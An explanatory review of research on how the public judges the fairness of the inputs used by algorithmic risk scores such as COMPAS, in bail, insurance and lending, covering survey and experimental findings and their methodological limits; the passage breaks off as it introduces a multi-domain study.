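# Public acceptance of algorithmic decisions and the inputs they use

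## What is an input, and what counts as accepting a decision?

Courts, lenders, insurers, welfare agencies and employers use algorithms to score people on, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or a borrower is to default. Over roughly the past decade, psychologists and computer scientists have run surveys and experiments on what the public thinks of these scores. Much of that work concerns the information used to produce a score, because people may object to even a correct prediction if it uses facts they think nobody should hold against a person. Older research in social psychology had found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. The newer studies in effect test whether people see the choice of information as part of the procedure.

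### From inputs to a decision

An input is a piece of information about a person that an algorithm uses. Many papers call it a feature. For example, after an arrest, a judge has to decide whether to release the defendant until trial, and a bail risk score predicts what the defendant will do if released. One commercial scale, the Pretrial Release Risk Scale II, uses eight inputs. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) lists them as the number of pending charges, the type of the current offence, past jail sentences of more than 30 days, missed court hearings, arrests while on pretrial release, any history of drug abuse, time spent living in the community, and employment status.

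The scale's maker built it from the records of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. The maker checked which of them had missed court or been arrested for a new felony after release, then fitted a weight to each input so that the weighted sum tracked that outcome. The public cannot see the weights, so this example uses invented ones. Each pending charge adds 0.3, each missed hearing adds 0.4, and being unemployed adds 0.2. An unemployed defendant with two pending charges and one missed hearing then gets a raw prediction of 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2.

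The software then compares the raw score with a set of cut points, which convert it to a number from 1 to 10 and then to a label of low, medium or high. If "high" starts at 1.1, this defendant is high risk; with one fewer pending charge, the total would be 0.9 and the label medium. Moving a cut point changes people's labels without changing any input or weight, and choosing where to put it means deciding how many mistakes of each kind a court will accept. The judge then decides how to act on the label.

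Accuracy is how often a model's predictions turn out right. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. If any score above "low" counts as a prediction of reoffending, the scores were right for 4,716 of 7,214 people, or 65%. A second measure is the share of people with those higher scores who reoffended, which was 61%. A third common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a model ranks a random person who went on to offend above a random person who did not; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

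The eight-input bail scale was made by removing age from an earlier version. With age, the scale's AUC was 0.688 after a correction for over-optimism, and without it 0.673. In the public surveys, people answer questions like whether such a small loss is worth accepting. Some places don't allow the choice. New York, for example, bars pretrial instruments from using age, sex or marital status.

Race and sex are the standard examples of a sensitive attribute, a trait that law or custom protects from being held against a person. Withholding such an attribute from a model is called blinding. A blinded model may still have access to a proxy, which is a permitted input, or combination of inputs, that carries information about an excluded one. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, give the example of a question about how hard the defendant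 finds it to get a job above minimum wage. The answer carries a good deal of information about social class, even though the question doesn't ask about it.

### COMPAS

The bail scale is part of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product that the company Northpointe (now equivant) first developed in the 1990s. Much of the research on inputs uses COMPAS, surely in part because ProPublica obtained the Broward scores through a public records request and released its data.

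The full questionnaire has 137 items, takes about an hour and requires an interview, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*. Some items come from court files, such as past parole violations. Others cover the person's life and opinions, such as whether they often feel left out of things, whether they think a hungry person has a right to steal, and whether a parent was ever arrested.

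Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of scale built from the answers. Risk scales predict new offences, while need scales describe problems such as drug use or isolation so that staff can plan treatment. According to the guide, the violence risk score is a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking supervision rules, and problems with work and education. Age has a large effect. In one worked example, a man of 51 who was first arrested at 33 scores 3 out of 10 for future violence, although he is in the top tenth for past violence. He would have scored 8 if he had been 25 and first arrested at 16.

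The scores are also relative. A 4 means that about 60% of a comparison group look riskier, so a "low" score in a dangerous group may not mean low risk. By default, people are compared with others of their own sex, so sex affects the final score even though it isn't part of the sum.

The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) warns judges and lawyers that not every answer to the COMPAS questionnaire affects the risk scores. The best-known survey, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), told participants that the Broward program takes into account each of ten inputs, including the quality of a defendant's social life. But nothing in Northpointe's guide suggests that feeling left out of things, for example, raises anyone's risk score. The survey is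 therefore better evidence of what people think of such inputs than of what they would think of COMPAS if they knew how it worked. Outsiders cannot settle which inputs affect the scores, because the formula is secret. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct it and found that the scores did not seem to follow the straight-line relationship with age that the documentation describes, though their reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the company could check.

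Broward County used the scores mainly to decide on release before trial. Elsewhere they guide probation, prison programmes and parole, and courts now see them at sentencing too. An undated list from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs shows COMPAS in use in eight states and Washington, DC, but has no data for many other states, including Florida. COMPAS is still heavily used. Staff in Wisconsin completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), and the risk level there affects how closely agents supervise people and who gets priority for programmes. Officially, the score is only advice for the person making the decision. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the computer in about a tenth of cases and encourages them to override it.

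### Fair procedures and fair outcomes

People have complained about COMPAS in two ways. One complaint is that a court should not ask whether a defendant's father was ever arrested. This concerns procedural fairness, which is fairness in how a decision is made. The other complaint, from ProPublica, concerns outcome fairness, which is fairness in how decisions or errors fall across people and groups. Among Broward defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants but only 23% of white defendants had scores above "low". Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had low scores.

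Making an algorithm's inputs fair does not necessarily make its errors fair, or vice versa. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so a single input with no obvious connection to race can still produce uneven errors across racial groups. A designer could probably even out the errors by including race in the formula, but many people would call that procedure unfair.

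The idea that people care about procedure in its own right goes back to *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker. In laboratory disputes, they separated control over the decision from control over the process, meaning who gathers and presents the evidence. Participants tended to prefer having a third party decide while the disputants ran their own cases, and they were more satisfied with the verdict under this arrangement, including when they lost.

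A risk score gives a defendant very little control of that kind. In the eight-input bail scale, only employment status and time at the current address require an interview; staff can take the other six inputs from files. Because the defendant makes no case, people are left to judge mainly which facts the designers chose and whether those facts are right.

Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, gave a broader account in 1980, with six criteria for a fair procedure. *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria* (Morse, Teodorescu and Bart, 2024) applies them to hiring algorithms. Two of the six directly concern inputs. Leventhal's accuracy criterion requires that a decision rest on good information, which differs from how often a model's predictions turn out right. A model can predict well on average and still have the wrong criminal record for one defendant. The ethicality criterion requires that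 the procedure fit people's moral standards, and it covers objections to prying questions or to judging people by their relatives.

Three more bear partly on inputs. Bias suppression means keeping the decision-maker's prejudices and self-interest out, and blinding is an attempt to do this. Representativeness means that the process reflects the concerns of the groups it affects, which could include giving them a say in choosing the inputs. Correctability means that people can get mistakes put right. Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases of people who got wrong COMPAS scores because of errors in their criminal histories and had no way to correct them after the decision. Consistency, the sixth, means treating people alike over time. An algorithm has an easy advantage here because the same answers always give the same score.

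The psychologist Tom Tyler tested the idea outside the laboratory. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed Chicago residents about the police and courts and interviewed some of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities used fair procedures were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and those who regarded them as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Fear of punishment was a weaker predictor of obeying the law. These findings are correlations and rely on people's own reports of their behaviour. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in 2017 that researchers had still not shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law more. Studies of algorithms mostly examine how procedures affect attitudes, not whether those attitudes affect behaviour.

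### Four things that "acceptance" can mean

A defendant might accept a bail decision made with an algorithm in several senses. They might find the decision fair. They might trust the algorithm, expecting that it works properly and isn't meant to harm them. They might comply by turning up to court, perhaps only because the alternative is jail. Or they might see the court as legitimate, believing that it has the right to decide and that they ought to obey. A defendant can think the decision is unfair and still see the court as legitimate.

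Making a procedure seem fairer doesn't necessarily raise trust by the same amount, let alone willingness to take part. In a hiring experiment, Morse and colleagues asked 575 US workers to imagine a job posting from a company that screens applicants by algorithm. One version added that the algorithm was blind to traits such as race and gender. People who read that version rated the procedure fairer than a control group did, 3.57 against 3.35 on a five-point scale. Trust in the company was about the same, at 3.30 against 3.25, and interest in applying rose only from 2.86 to 2.97, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Yet fairness and trust were closely correlated across individuals (0.79), so anyone relying on a survey alone would have expected raising one to raise the other by a similar amount. The researchers did find signs of a small indirect effect on trust through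 the fairness ratings.

All four of these are facts about people's minds or behaviour. Researchers call belief in a decision-maker's right to decide perceived legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker has that right, whatever people believe. Rudin and colleagues, for example, argue that it is unfair to make life-changing decisions with an error-prone system that gives people no clear, checkable explanation. A survey finding that nobody minded would not affect their argument. Whether public agreement can ever add to normative legitimacy is a philosophical question, and surveys can provide at most one premise for answering it.

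### How researchers measure these judgments

The simplest way to measure acceptance is a rating scale. In the autumn of 2017, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 576 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that it is fair to use a given input in bail decisions. Such ratings are good for comparing inputs and seeing how much people disagree. They don't show how much worse people would let predictions get in order to exclude an input, because respondents can reject every input without having to accept worse predictions.

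Most of these surveys use a vignette, a short invented or simplified scenario. If researchers randomly vary only one sentence, any difference in the answers comes from that sentence, which is how Morse and colleagues could isolate the effect of blinding. Vignettes are also easy to adapt to different subjects and places. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, gave university students in Bangladesh five of them, on subjects from ride-sharing to beauty filters. But respondents are only imagining the situation, and they sometimes miss the point. Another version of the hiring notice promised that black and white applicants would have similar chances of an interview, yet its readers were not significantly more likely than the control group to say that the algorithm ensured equal outcomes. That version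 also didn't raise fairness ratings, which may mean that people don't care about equal outcomes, or just that they didn't take in the sentence.

A conjoint design makes respondents weigh trade-offs. They see two options side by side, such as two bail tools, each with a randomly drawn set of inputs, level of accuracy and degree of human oversight, and choose one. They then repeat this with new pairs. Because the attributes vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of one by averaging over the others. If respondents choose tools that use family arrests 42% of the time and tools that don't 58% of the time, using that input lowers a tool's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points. Researchers can then compare the effect of inputs with the effects of accuracy and oversight. But the results depend on the range of options (accuracy will look unimportant if it only varies from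 70% to 72%), the average can hide a minority with very strong feelings, and respondents may choose the better of two tools without finding it acceptable.

Finally, some experiments put money at stake. In a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, participants earned more for better forecasts and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human. Many rejected the model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed the human, a pattern the researchers named algorithm aversion. Such choices are harder to dismiss than opinions that carry no consequences. But the stakes are usually a few dollars at most, and losing a bonus is very different from spending a night in jail, so even these experiments provide little evidence of how a real defendant would respond.

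## Which inputs do people judge fair, and why?

People mostly accept inputs that describe what someone has done in the same area of life as the decision, such as past crimes for bail or past accidents for car insurance. They mostly reject inputs about a person's relatives, shopping or schooling. They split on many other inputs, sometimes almost evenly, and the reasons are less clear. The main surveys date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI an everyday tool, so the exact percentages may have changed since.

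### Ten inputs to a bail decision

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues put their bail questions to two groups of Americans. One was 196 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The other was 380 people whom a survey company recruited to roughly match the census on sex, education and politics. Respondents rated one input at a time, each illustrated by a sample question, such as how often the defendant has trouble paying bills. The table shows the Mechanical Turk workers' answers, counting ratings of 5 to 7 as fair and 1 to 3 as unfair.

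| Input | Fair | Unfair | Agreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Stability of employment and living situation | 62% | 29% | 0.20 |
| Personality | 46% | 44% | 0.14 |
| Criminal attitudes | 40% | 51% | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% | 0.27 |
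| Quality of social life and free time | 23% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Education and school behaviour | 21% | 71% | 0.29 |

More than half of the crowd workers rejected five of the ten inputs. None of the ten directly records race or sex, so anti-discrimination law does not restrict their use. People's objections evidently go well beyond the traits the law protects.

The researchers measured agreement using Shannon entropy, which is highest when answers are spread evenly over the options and zero when everyone picks the same one. They rescaled it and subtracted it from 1, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means an even split across the options. The figures in the table were calculated after grouping the answers into fair, neutral and unfair. Personality, which 46% rated fair, 44% unfair and 10% neutral, scores only 0.14.

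The measure ignores how far apart the options are. On the full seven-point scale, a group split evenly between 5 and 6 would score the same as a group split evenly between 1 and 7, even though the second group disagrees much more. Agreement is also low for the least popular inputs. Education and school behaviour scores 0.29, because a fifth of the crowd workers thought it fair to use. The researchers suggest that opinion on such inputs may still be forming, whereas anti-discrimination laws reflect an older consensus about race and sex.

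The census-matched group ranked the inputs in a similar order to the crowd workers, but its members agreed with each other less. The researchers think this is because the group was more varied. They also thought the crowd workers gave higher-quality answers, so careless answers in the census-matched group could explain some of the extra disagreement.

### Eight properties of an input

The researchers theorize that people judge an input by its underlying properties, and they took eight candidate properties from law, philosophy and social science. Three come from the rules of evidence. Reliability is whether anyone can assess the input dependably. For example, asking defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal may be a poor way to learn their attitude to crime. Relevance is whether the input seems to bear on the decision. School grades, for instance, may seem to have nothing to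 do with bail. Privacy is whether the information is the person's own business, as many would say of juvenile drug use.

Volitionality, or whether a person could change an input by their own choices, comes from luck egalitarianism, the philosophical view that people should answer for their choices but not for circumstances they did not choose. For example, a defendant did not choose whether their father was ever arrested.

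Two properties concern the effects of an input or of using it. One is whether the input causes the outcome, as when someone thinks facing a serious charge makes a defendant more likely to breach bail. The other is whether using the input could trap people in a vicious cycle. If courts lock people up longer because their friends have criminal records, more people may end up with friends who have records, and those people will then look riskier too.

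The last two concern discrimination. An input may cause disparity in outcomes, meaning its use hurts a legally protected group. Neighbourhood crime could do this if some racial groups are more likely to live in dangerous areas. Membership of a protected group may also cause the input, for example if a person's race affects how many of their friends the police have arrested.

In a pilot survey, researchers asked people to pick the reasons for their ratings from a list of eight, or to choose "other". People cited relevance in 74% of answers, and reliability and whether the input causes the outcome in more than 40% each. Every listed reason appeared in at least 15% of answers, and "other" in fewer than 3%. The low figure for "other" is weaker evidence that the list is complete than it seems, because ticking a listed reason is easier than writing your own.

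The main survey asked people to rate the fairness of each input and its eight properties, again from 1 to 7, which let the researchers estimate how much each property counted. Relevance counted far more than any other. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds that a person called an input fair by 2.47. If a person is equally likely to call an input fair or unfair, one more point of relevance raises the chance of "fair" from 50% to 71%. One more point for causing the outcome or for reliability raises it to about 56%, and one more for volitionality to 54%. One more point for a vicious cycle lowers it to 46%, and one more for privacy lowers it by less.

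The two discrimination properties had no significant relationship with how fair people judged an input to be. This is only weak evidence that people don't care about discrimination, because the list contained neither race nor sex and respondents disagreed widely about which inputs had these properties. The researchers don't expect the weights to hold for other kinds of decision.

### Do people disagree about facts or about morals?

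The researchers also tested whether a single rule could predict anyone's fairness judgments from that person's property ratings. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the ratings into a probability that the person will call the input fair. They fitted the model on half of the judgments and tested it on the other half, repeating this for five random splits. The model correctly predicted about 88% of the crowd workers' judgments and 87% of the census-matched group's.

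For comparison, always guessing "fair" would have been right for 57% of the crowd workers' judgments, counting neutral judgments as fair, as the model did. For more than 85% of the crowd workers, the model got at least 80% of their judgments right.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people share most of their moral reasoning and disagree mainly about which properties an input has. One set of weights for the properties worked for most people, which would be unlikely if they weighed the properties very differently. For example, two people may both think that bail decisions should rest on things that make a defendant likely to abscond, while only one of them thinks that living in a dangerous neighbourhood does so.

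The property ratings fit this account. Agreement on volitionality and the four properties that involve cause and effect was below 0.5 for all ten inputs. Agreement on relevance, reliability and privacy was higher for at least some inputs. If the conclusion is right, it is hopeful, because evidence can sometimes settle factual disputes. The researchers suggest establishing the properties of each input from data and then applying the rule that most people share.

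The problem is that the same respondents supplied both sets of ratings. Someone who thinks it wrong to hold a father's arrest against his son may well rate the arrest irrelevant to the son's bail to express that objection. The model would then predict their fairness judgment very well, but only because that judgment had already shaped the property rating.

The researchers checked for one version of this problem by giving the property questions to a separate group who were never asked about fairness. The answers had almost the same distribution, so being asked about fairness doesn't seem to change how people rate the properties. But the separate group had still read that judges were using the input to decide on bail, and they could easily have disliked the idea without being asked about it.

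The wording of the relevance question makes this worse. Respondents rated whether information about the input "is relevant for making this decision". Some people will take this to mean that the information helps to predict what the defendant will do, and others that a judge ought to consider it. On the second reading, relevance means nearly the same thing as fairness, so it would be unsurprising that it outweighs everything else.

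Two details of the results also count against a fully shared rule. When a crowd worker and a census-matched respondent gave an input the same property ratings, the odds that the census-matched respondent called it fair were 1.54 times higher. This gap may reflect a real moral difference or a habit of choosing higher numbers. The model was also most accurate where people felt strongly. Among the crowd workers, ratings of 3 and 4 made up 17% of the judgments but about half of the model's mistakes.

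The researchers also argue that, for each input, the model's predictions are about as divided as people's real judgments. But if dislike of an input affects how people rate its properties, the ratings will reflect the same division. So the survey is good evidence that people's fairness judgments fit their other beliefs about an input, but much weaker evidence that changing those beliefs would change the judgments. A better test would give a random half of respondents new facts about an input and see whether their judgments changed.

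### Car insurance and loans

In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) used the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,095 adults, chosen to represent the US population, in February 2019. Everyone read about a car insurer trying to predict who would file claims and a lender trying to predict who would fall behind on a loan. Each company would charge risky customers more or turn them away. Respondents rated 16 inputs for each company from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). Kiviat told them that every input was predictive, which in principle removed that factual dispute from their ratings.

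Ten of the inputs appeared in both lists, and Kiviat reports these average ratings for them:

| Input | Car insurer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Credit score | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Zip code | 2.58 | 2.37 |
| Number of addresses in the past five years | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Sex | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Social media use | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.86 |
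| Websites visited | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

Among the inputs used only for the car insurer, accident history got the highest rating of all, 4.1. Data from a device that detects hard braking and sharp turns averaged 3.2, the time of day a person drives and where they drive both averaged 2.6, and home ownership and education averaged 2.2. For the lender, paying the rent on time averaged 4.0, ahead of paying bills for utilities (3.8), cable TV and childcare (both about 3.5). Smoking (2.3) and college major (2.1) got low ratings.

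Whether people thought an input was fair depended on the decision, so a general list of fair and unfair inputs would miss much of what they think. For example, 75% thought it fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, but only 33% thought it fair for a lender. For credit scores, 68% approved of the lender using them and 36% approved of the insurer doing so.

Respondents largely agreed on which inputs were most and least fair. About three quarters accepted accident history for insurance and rent payments for lending, and about as many rejected grocery purchases for insurance and race for lending. They were sometimes sharply divided on the inputs in between. For example, 36% thought it fair for a lender to consider how many addresses a person had had, and 37% thought it unfair. Similarly, 20% thought it very fair for an insurer to monitor how people drive, and 19% thought it very unfair.

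People rated web browsing, social media use and grocery shopping close to race and sex in fairness. Some scholars had expected people to be comfortable with data about behaviour because people can choose how they behave. Whether a person could change an input therefore seems to matter less than these scholars expected, as the small weight on volitionality in the bail survey also suggests.

### A logical link, and lumping people together

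Kiviat also asked people to explain some of their ratings in writing. By far the most common reason for calling an input fair was that it related to what the company wanted to predict. A few people simply accepted the company's statistics, but most looked for a connection that made sense to them. Some reasoned from similar behaviour, for example that someone who doesn't pay the TV bill probably won't pay back a loan. Others reasoned from character, like the respondent who thought that people who were responsible with credit would be responsible drivers. Reasoning from character can justify inputs much less closely related to the prediction, since recklessness or instability could show up in almost any part of someone's life.

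People who called an input unfair often said that it was irrelevant, but their main complaint was that it treated morally different people as if they were the same. For example, an insurer that knows only that someone has moved house five times can't tell whether the cause was evictions, promotions or military transfers. One respondent objected to data on night driving because "a person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." Many also pointed out that the person might not have controlled what the input measured. Medical bills can ruin a credit score, and an ex-spouse can be the one who pays for childcare late.

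These people didn't object to group averages in general. Respondents rarely made the same complaint about hard braking, even though a careful driver sometimes brakes hard to avoid a crash. They seem to accept being grouped with others who brake hard, presumably because they think most of those people drive badly. Kiviat concludes that inputs become contested when there are competing stories in the wider culture about what they mean.

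The disagreement is only partly about facts. Telling everyone that the inputs were predictive did not produce agreement. Some respondents refused to believe the correlation, but others granted that counting addresses might work for the lender on average and still thought it grossly unfair to individuals. More data on loan defaults would not answer their objection. Other facts might help a little, such as the share of frequent movers whom landlords have evicted, but people would still have to decide how many innocent movers it is acceptable to penalise.

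In their written answers, people explained their ratings of only seven inputs, all contested or fairly popular, and none of the lowest-rated ones. Kiviat's two reasons therefore explain why people disagree about some inputs better than they explain why people reject the use of race or grocery receipts. The survey also gave no information about which groups would end up paying more, so it is unsurprising that few people mentioned the effect on minorities or the poor.

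### Politics and personal experience

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022) examined whether disagreements about inputs follow familiar social divisions. In December 2021, the researchers asked 329 Americans about eight inputs from the Broward County data: the number of previous offences, the description and the seriousness of the current charge, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, age, sex and race. They recruited online and sought out conservatives and people who had served on a jury, been to prison or been the victim of a crime, whom online samples often lack. Even so, half of the final sample was liberal.

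Politics mattered most. The average fairness rating rose by about a quarter of a point out of seven for each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, or roughly one point between the extremes. The gap was widest for juvenile crime, at about a point and a half. Yet liberals and conservatives ranked the inputs in almost the same order, with current charges near the top and race at the bottom. A politically mixed committee could probably agree on which inputs to drop first, but would disagree about how many to drop.

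The researchers connect this with older findings that conservatives tend to attribute crime to individual choices, while liberals tend to attribute it to social conditions. Such beliefs mix fact and value, so the political gap doesn't show whether people disagree about facts or morals.

People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points less fair than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points less fair. They may have learned something about juvenile records that most people don't know, or seeing a hearing may have changed what they cared about. But only about 48 respondents had attended one, and the researchers compared ten personal characteristics across eight inputs, so some of the 80 results would look significant by chance. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

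Age, education and race had no clear relationship with the ratings. The researchers also did not find the self-interest they had looked for, such as young people objecting more to the use of age. Other studies also found that demographics matter little. One that covered six kinds of decision found only 21 significant links out of 4,536, and in a Dutch survey age, sex and education did not predict how fair people thought automated decisions were. But the 2022 sample was big enough to detect only medium or large differences, so smaller ones may well exist.

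### Evidence from Germany and Britain

German evidence on car and health insurance suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Americans. *Acceptance of criteria for health and driver scoring in the general public* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2021) reports an early 2018 telephone survey of 2,215 people. Half heard about a car insurer that sets prices by driving behaviour, and the rest about a health insurer that sets prices by healthy habits. For the car insurer, 72% thought it justified to consider texting while driving, about 46% speeding, about 46% harsh braking, 22% driving in cities and 10% driving at night. For the health insurer, 58% thought it justified to consider smoking, 55% attendance at recommended cancer screenings, 39% alcohol, 32% weight, 18% walking six kilometres a day and 9% sleep.

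The share of Germans who accepted the use of harsh braking is close to the American share, 50%. Far fewer Germans than Americans accepted the use of night driving, which about 30% of Americans thought fair. But the German interviewers described recording people's driving with a mobile phone and asked what was "justified" instead of "fair", so the wording may explain some of the difference.

These people sometimes accepted an input with less evidence behind it than one they rejected. According to the researchers' review of the evidence, driving at night has a proven effect on safety, yet hardly anyone accepted it as an input. The researchers classed the health effect of screening as unknown, yet a majority accepted screening as an input. This fits what Americans wrote about night shifts. Insurers' choices also differed from public opinion. Every German car insurer with a tariff based on driving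 behavior scored braking or acceleration, but only 22% scored texting.

A small change in wording could affect support more than who was answering. Some respondents heard that good behaviour would lower their premium, and others that bad behaviour would raise it. Support for using speed was 62% in the discount version and 31% in the surcharge version. Support for using texting rose from 66% to 78%, and support for using smoking barely changed. Men and women never differed by more than nine points on any input. Age made a larger difference for speeding, which 54% of people under 50 accepted, compared with 39% of older people. A single percentage for public support of an input is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether people expected a reward or a penalty.

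Another German study, *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024), let people use their own words from the start. The researchers analysed 3,697 written answers from July 2021, collected in an experiment by Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (*Humans versus machines*, 2022). Each person read about a computer program that helped to make a decision in banking, hiring, criminal justice or unemployment services, rated how fair this was, and explained why. Szafran and Bach read all the answers and sorted the reasons into 23 types.

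About a quarter of the reasons were about flaws in the data. The most common, given in 600 answers, was that data cannot capture a whole life. One person pointed out that a gap in a CV might be three years of cancer treatment. In another 252 answers, people said the data might be false, and in 225 that it might be out of date, since people change. Concerns about false data and privacy came up more often when the program also used information from the internet. In only 11 answers did people mention that past discrimination could be built into the training data, and in 134 that such programs might shut some people out of jobs or credit.

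The largest group of reasons, 43%, was about human beings. In 745 answers, people said that everyone is unique and nobody should be judged by comparison with others. This resembles the American complaint about lumping people together but goes further, since it would rule out almost any input. Relevance, the leading reason in the bail survey, isn't among the 23 types, probably because people judging a single input consider whether it fits the decision, while people judging a whole automated decision first consider whether a machine should be making it.

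The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* describes a British experiment that asked people to act on their opinions. The team, a consultancy that began inside the UK government, ran it in August and September 2019. Some participants played bankers and chose how their bank would assess loans. Bank A used financial facts such as salary and debt, and choosing it paid £5. Bank B used "advanced computing techniques" and more personal information, and choosing it paid £6.50. Then 1,828 other people, the spectators, each saw a pair of bankers who had chosen differently and decided whether to move money between them. The spectators' decisions did not affect their own pay, but the researchers paid the bankers according to one in five of those decisions.

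A control group read only these descriptions. Three other groups also read that some of Bank B's inputs might lead it to offer different credit to certain people. One read about information linked to sex, such as occupation, one about information linked to ethnicity, such as postcode, and one about social media data. On average, the control group moved 28p from the Bank B banker to the Bank A banker. The other groups moved 62p, 63p and 76p respectively, and the differences between these three amounts were not statistically significant. Moving 75p would have left the two bankers with equal amounts, and the share of spectators who moved more than that rose from 17.5% to 33%.

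These spectators treated social media data about as harshly as proxies for sex and ethnicity, much as Kiviat's respondents did. But the added sentence mentioned unequal credit as well as the inputs, so the experiment can't separate dislike of the inputs from dislike of the result. For comparison, spectators in the control group said they would move 155p if Bank B avoided UK tax, 127p more than for the original Bank B. The extra penalty for the disputed inputs was about a third of that.

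According to the report's summary, the people most at risk of discrimination may have felt most strongly, but the evidence was inconclusive. The detailed results provide even weaker support. Women didn't punish the use of information linked to sex significantly more than men did, and the experiment could reliably detect a difference between white and non-white spectators only if it exceeded 100p, more than twice the main effect.

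Finally, the team asked the spectators whether they would change their decision if Bank B's predictions were the more accurate ones. The control group's average transfer disappeared. In the other three groups it fell to between 44p and 49p, so most of the penalty remained. No money depended on this answer.

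## Does higher accuracy make a disputed input acceptable?

In other studies, accuracy persuaded people much more than it persuaded the British spectators. In one large study, whether someone believed an input would make decisions more accurate was usually the best predictor of whether they thought it fair. In an earlier survey, the share of people who accepted using race in a bail score doubled once they assumed it improved the predictions.

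Some related work compares accuracy with equality but barely addresses inputs. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2019 American experiment by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause in which participants cared more about accuracy than about equality when the stakes were high. Someone who holds that view could still not want a court to ask about a defendant's family.

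### Assuming that an input improves accuracy

In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 American workers on Mechanical Turk about nine inputs from the Broward County data. For each input, the workers said whether it was fair to use it to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, and then whether it was fair "if it makes the estimation more accurate". The table gives the percentage who answered "fair".

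| Input | No assumption | If it improves accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% |
| Seriousness of the charge | 85% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 69% |
| Age | 44% | 61% |
| Sex | 26% | 55% |
| Race | 21% | 42% |

The assumption of higher accuracy turned a small minority in favour of using sex into a small majority. It made much less difference to the charges and the juvenile record, partly because fewer people were left to persuade. Of the 79% who had not called race fair, a little over a quarter changed their minds, after allowing for the few who moved the other way. The equivalent figure was about two fifths for sex, 30% for age and 23% for juvenile felonies. Opposition to using race was therefore about as easy to change as opposition to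 using juvenile felonies, but it was much more common. Race was still the input that the fewest people called fair, with 58% unwilling to do so.

The same people answered both questions in a row, so they could easily see what had changed, and some may have changed their answer because they thought they were expected to. They also weren't told how much more accurate the estimate would be, so some may have imagined a tiny gain and others a huge one.

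*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger repeat. In it, 200 workers judged the Broward inputs, and 200 workers judged 30 inputs for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police was carrying an illegal weapon. Approval was again higher if the input improved accuracy, and the inputs kept roughly the same order.

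The researchers discarded the answers of a few workers they considered anomalous, including those who called an input fair but then called it unfair when assuming it improved accuracy. With those answers removed, the assumption of higher accuracy could only raise approval or leave it unchanged. Removing them probably had little effect on the results, because the 2016 survey kept such people and they made up less than 5% of the answers to any question.

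### Six kinds of decision

The largest study of the question is Albach and Wright's *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021), reported in full in Albach's master's thesis of the same title (2021). Between November 2019 and June 2020, they surveyed 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers about six decisions: whether to grant bail, whether child protection staff should investigate a tip, which hospital patients should get extra care to prevent their readmission, how much to charge for insurance, whether to grant a loan, and who should get unemployment aid. Each decision had a list of eight to ten inputs, for 56 in total. Several lists came from real systems, such as the tool that helps child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and a Polish government program that sorted unemployed people into three categories.

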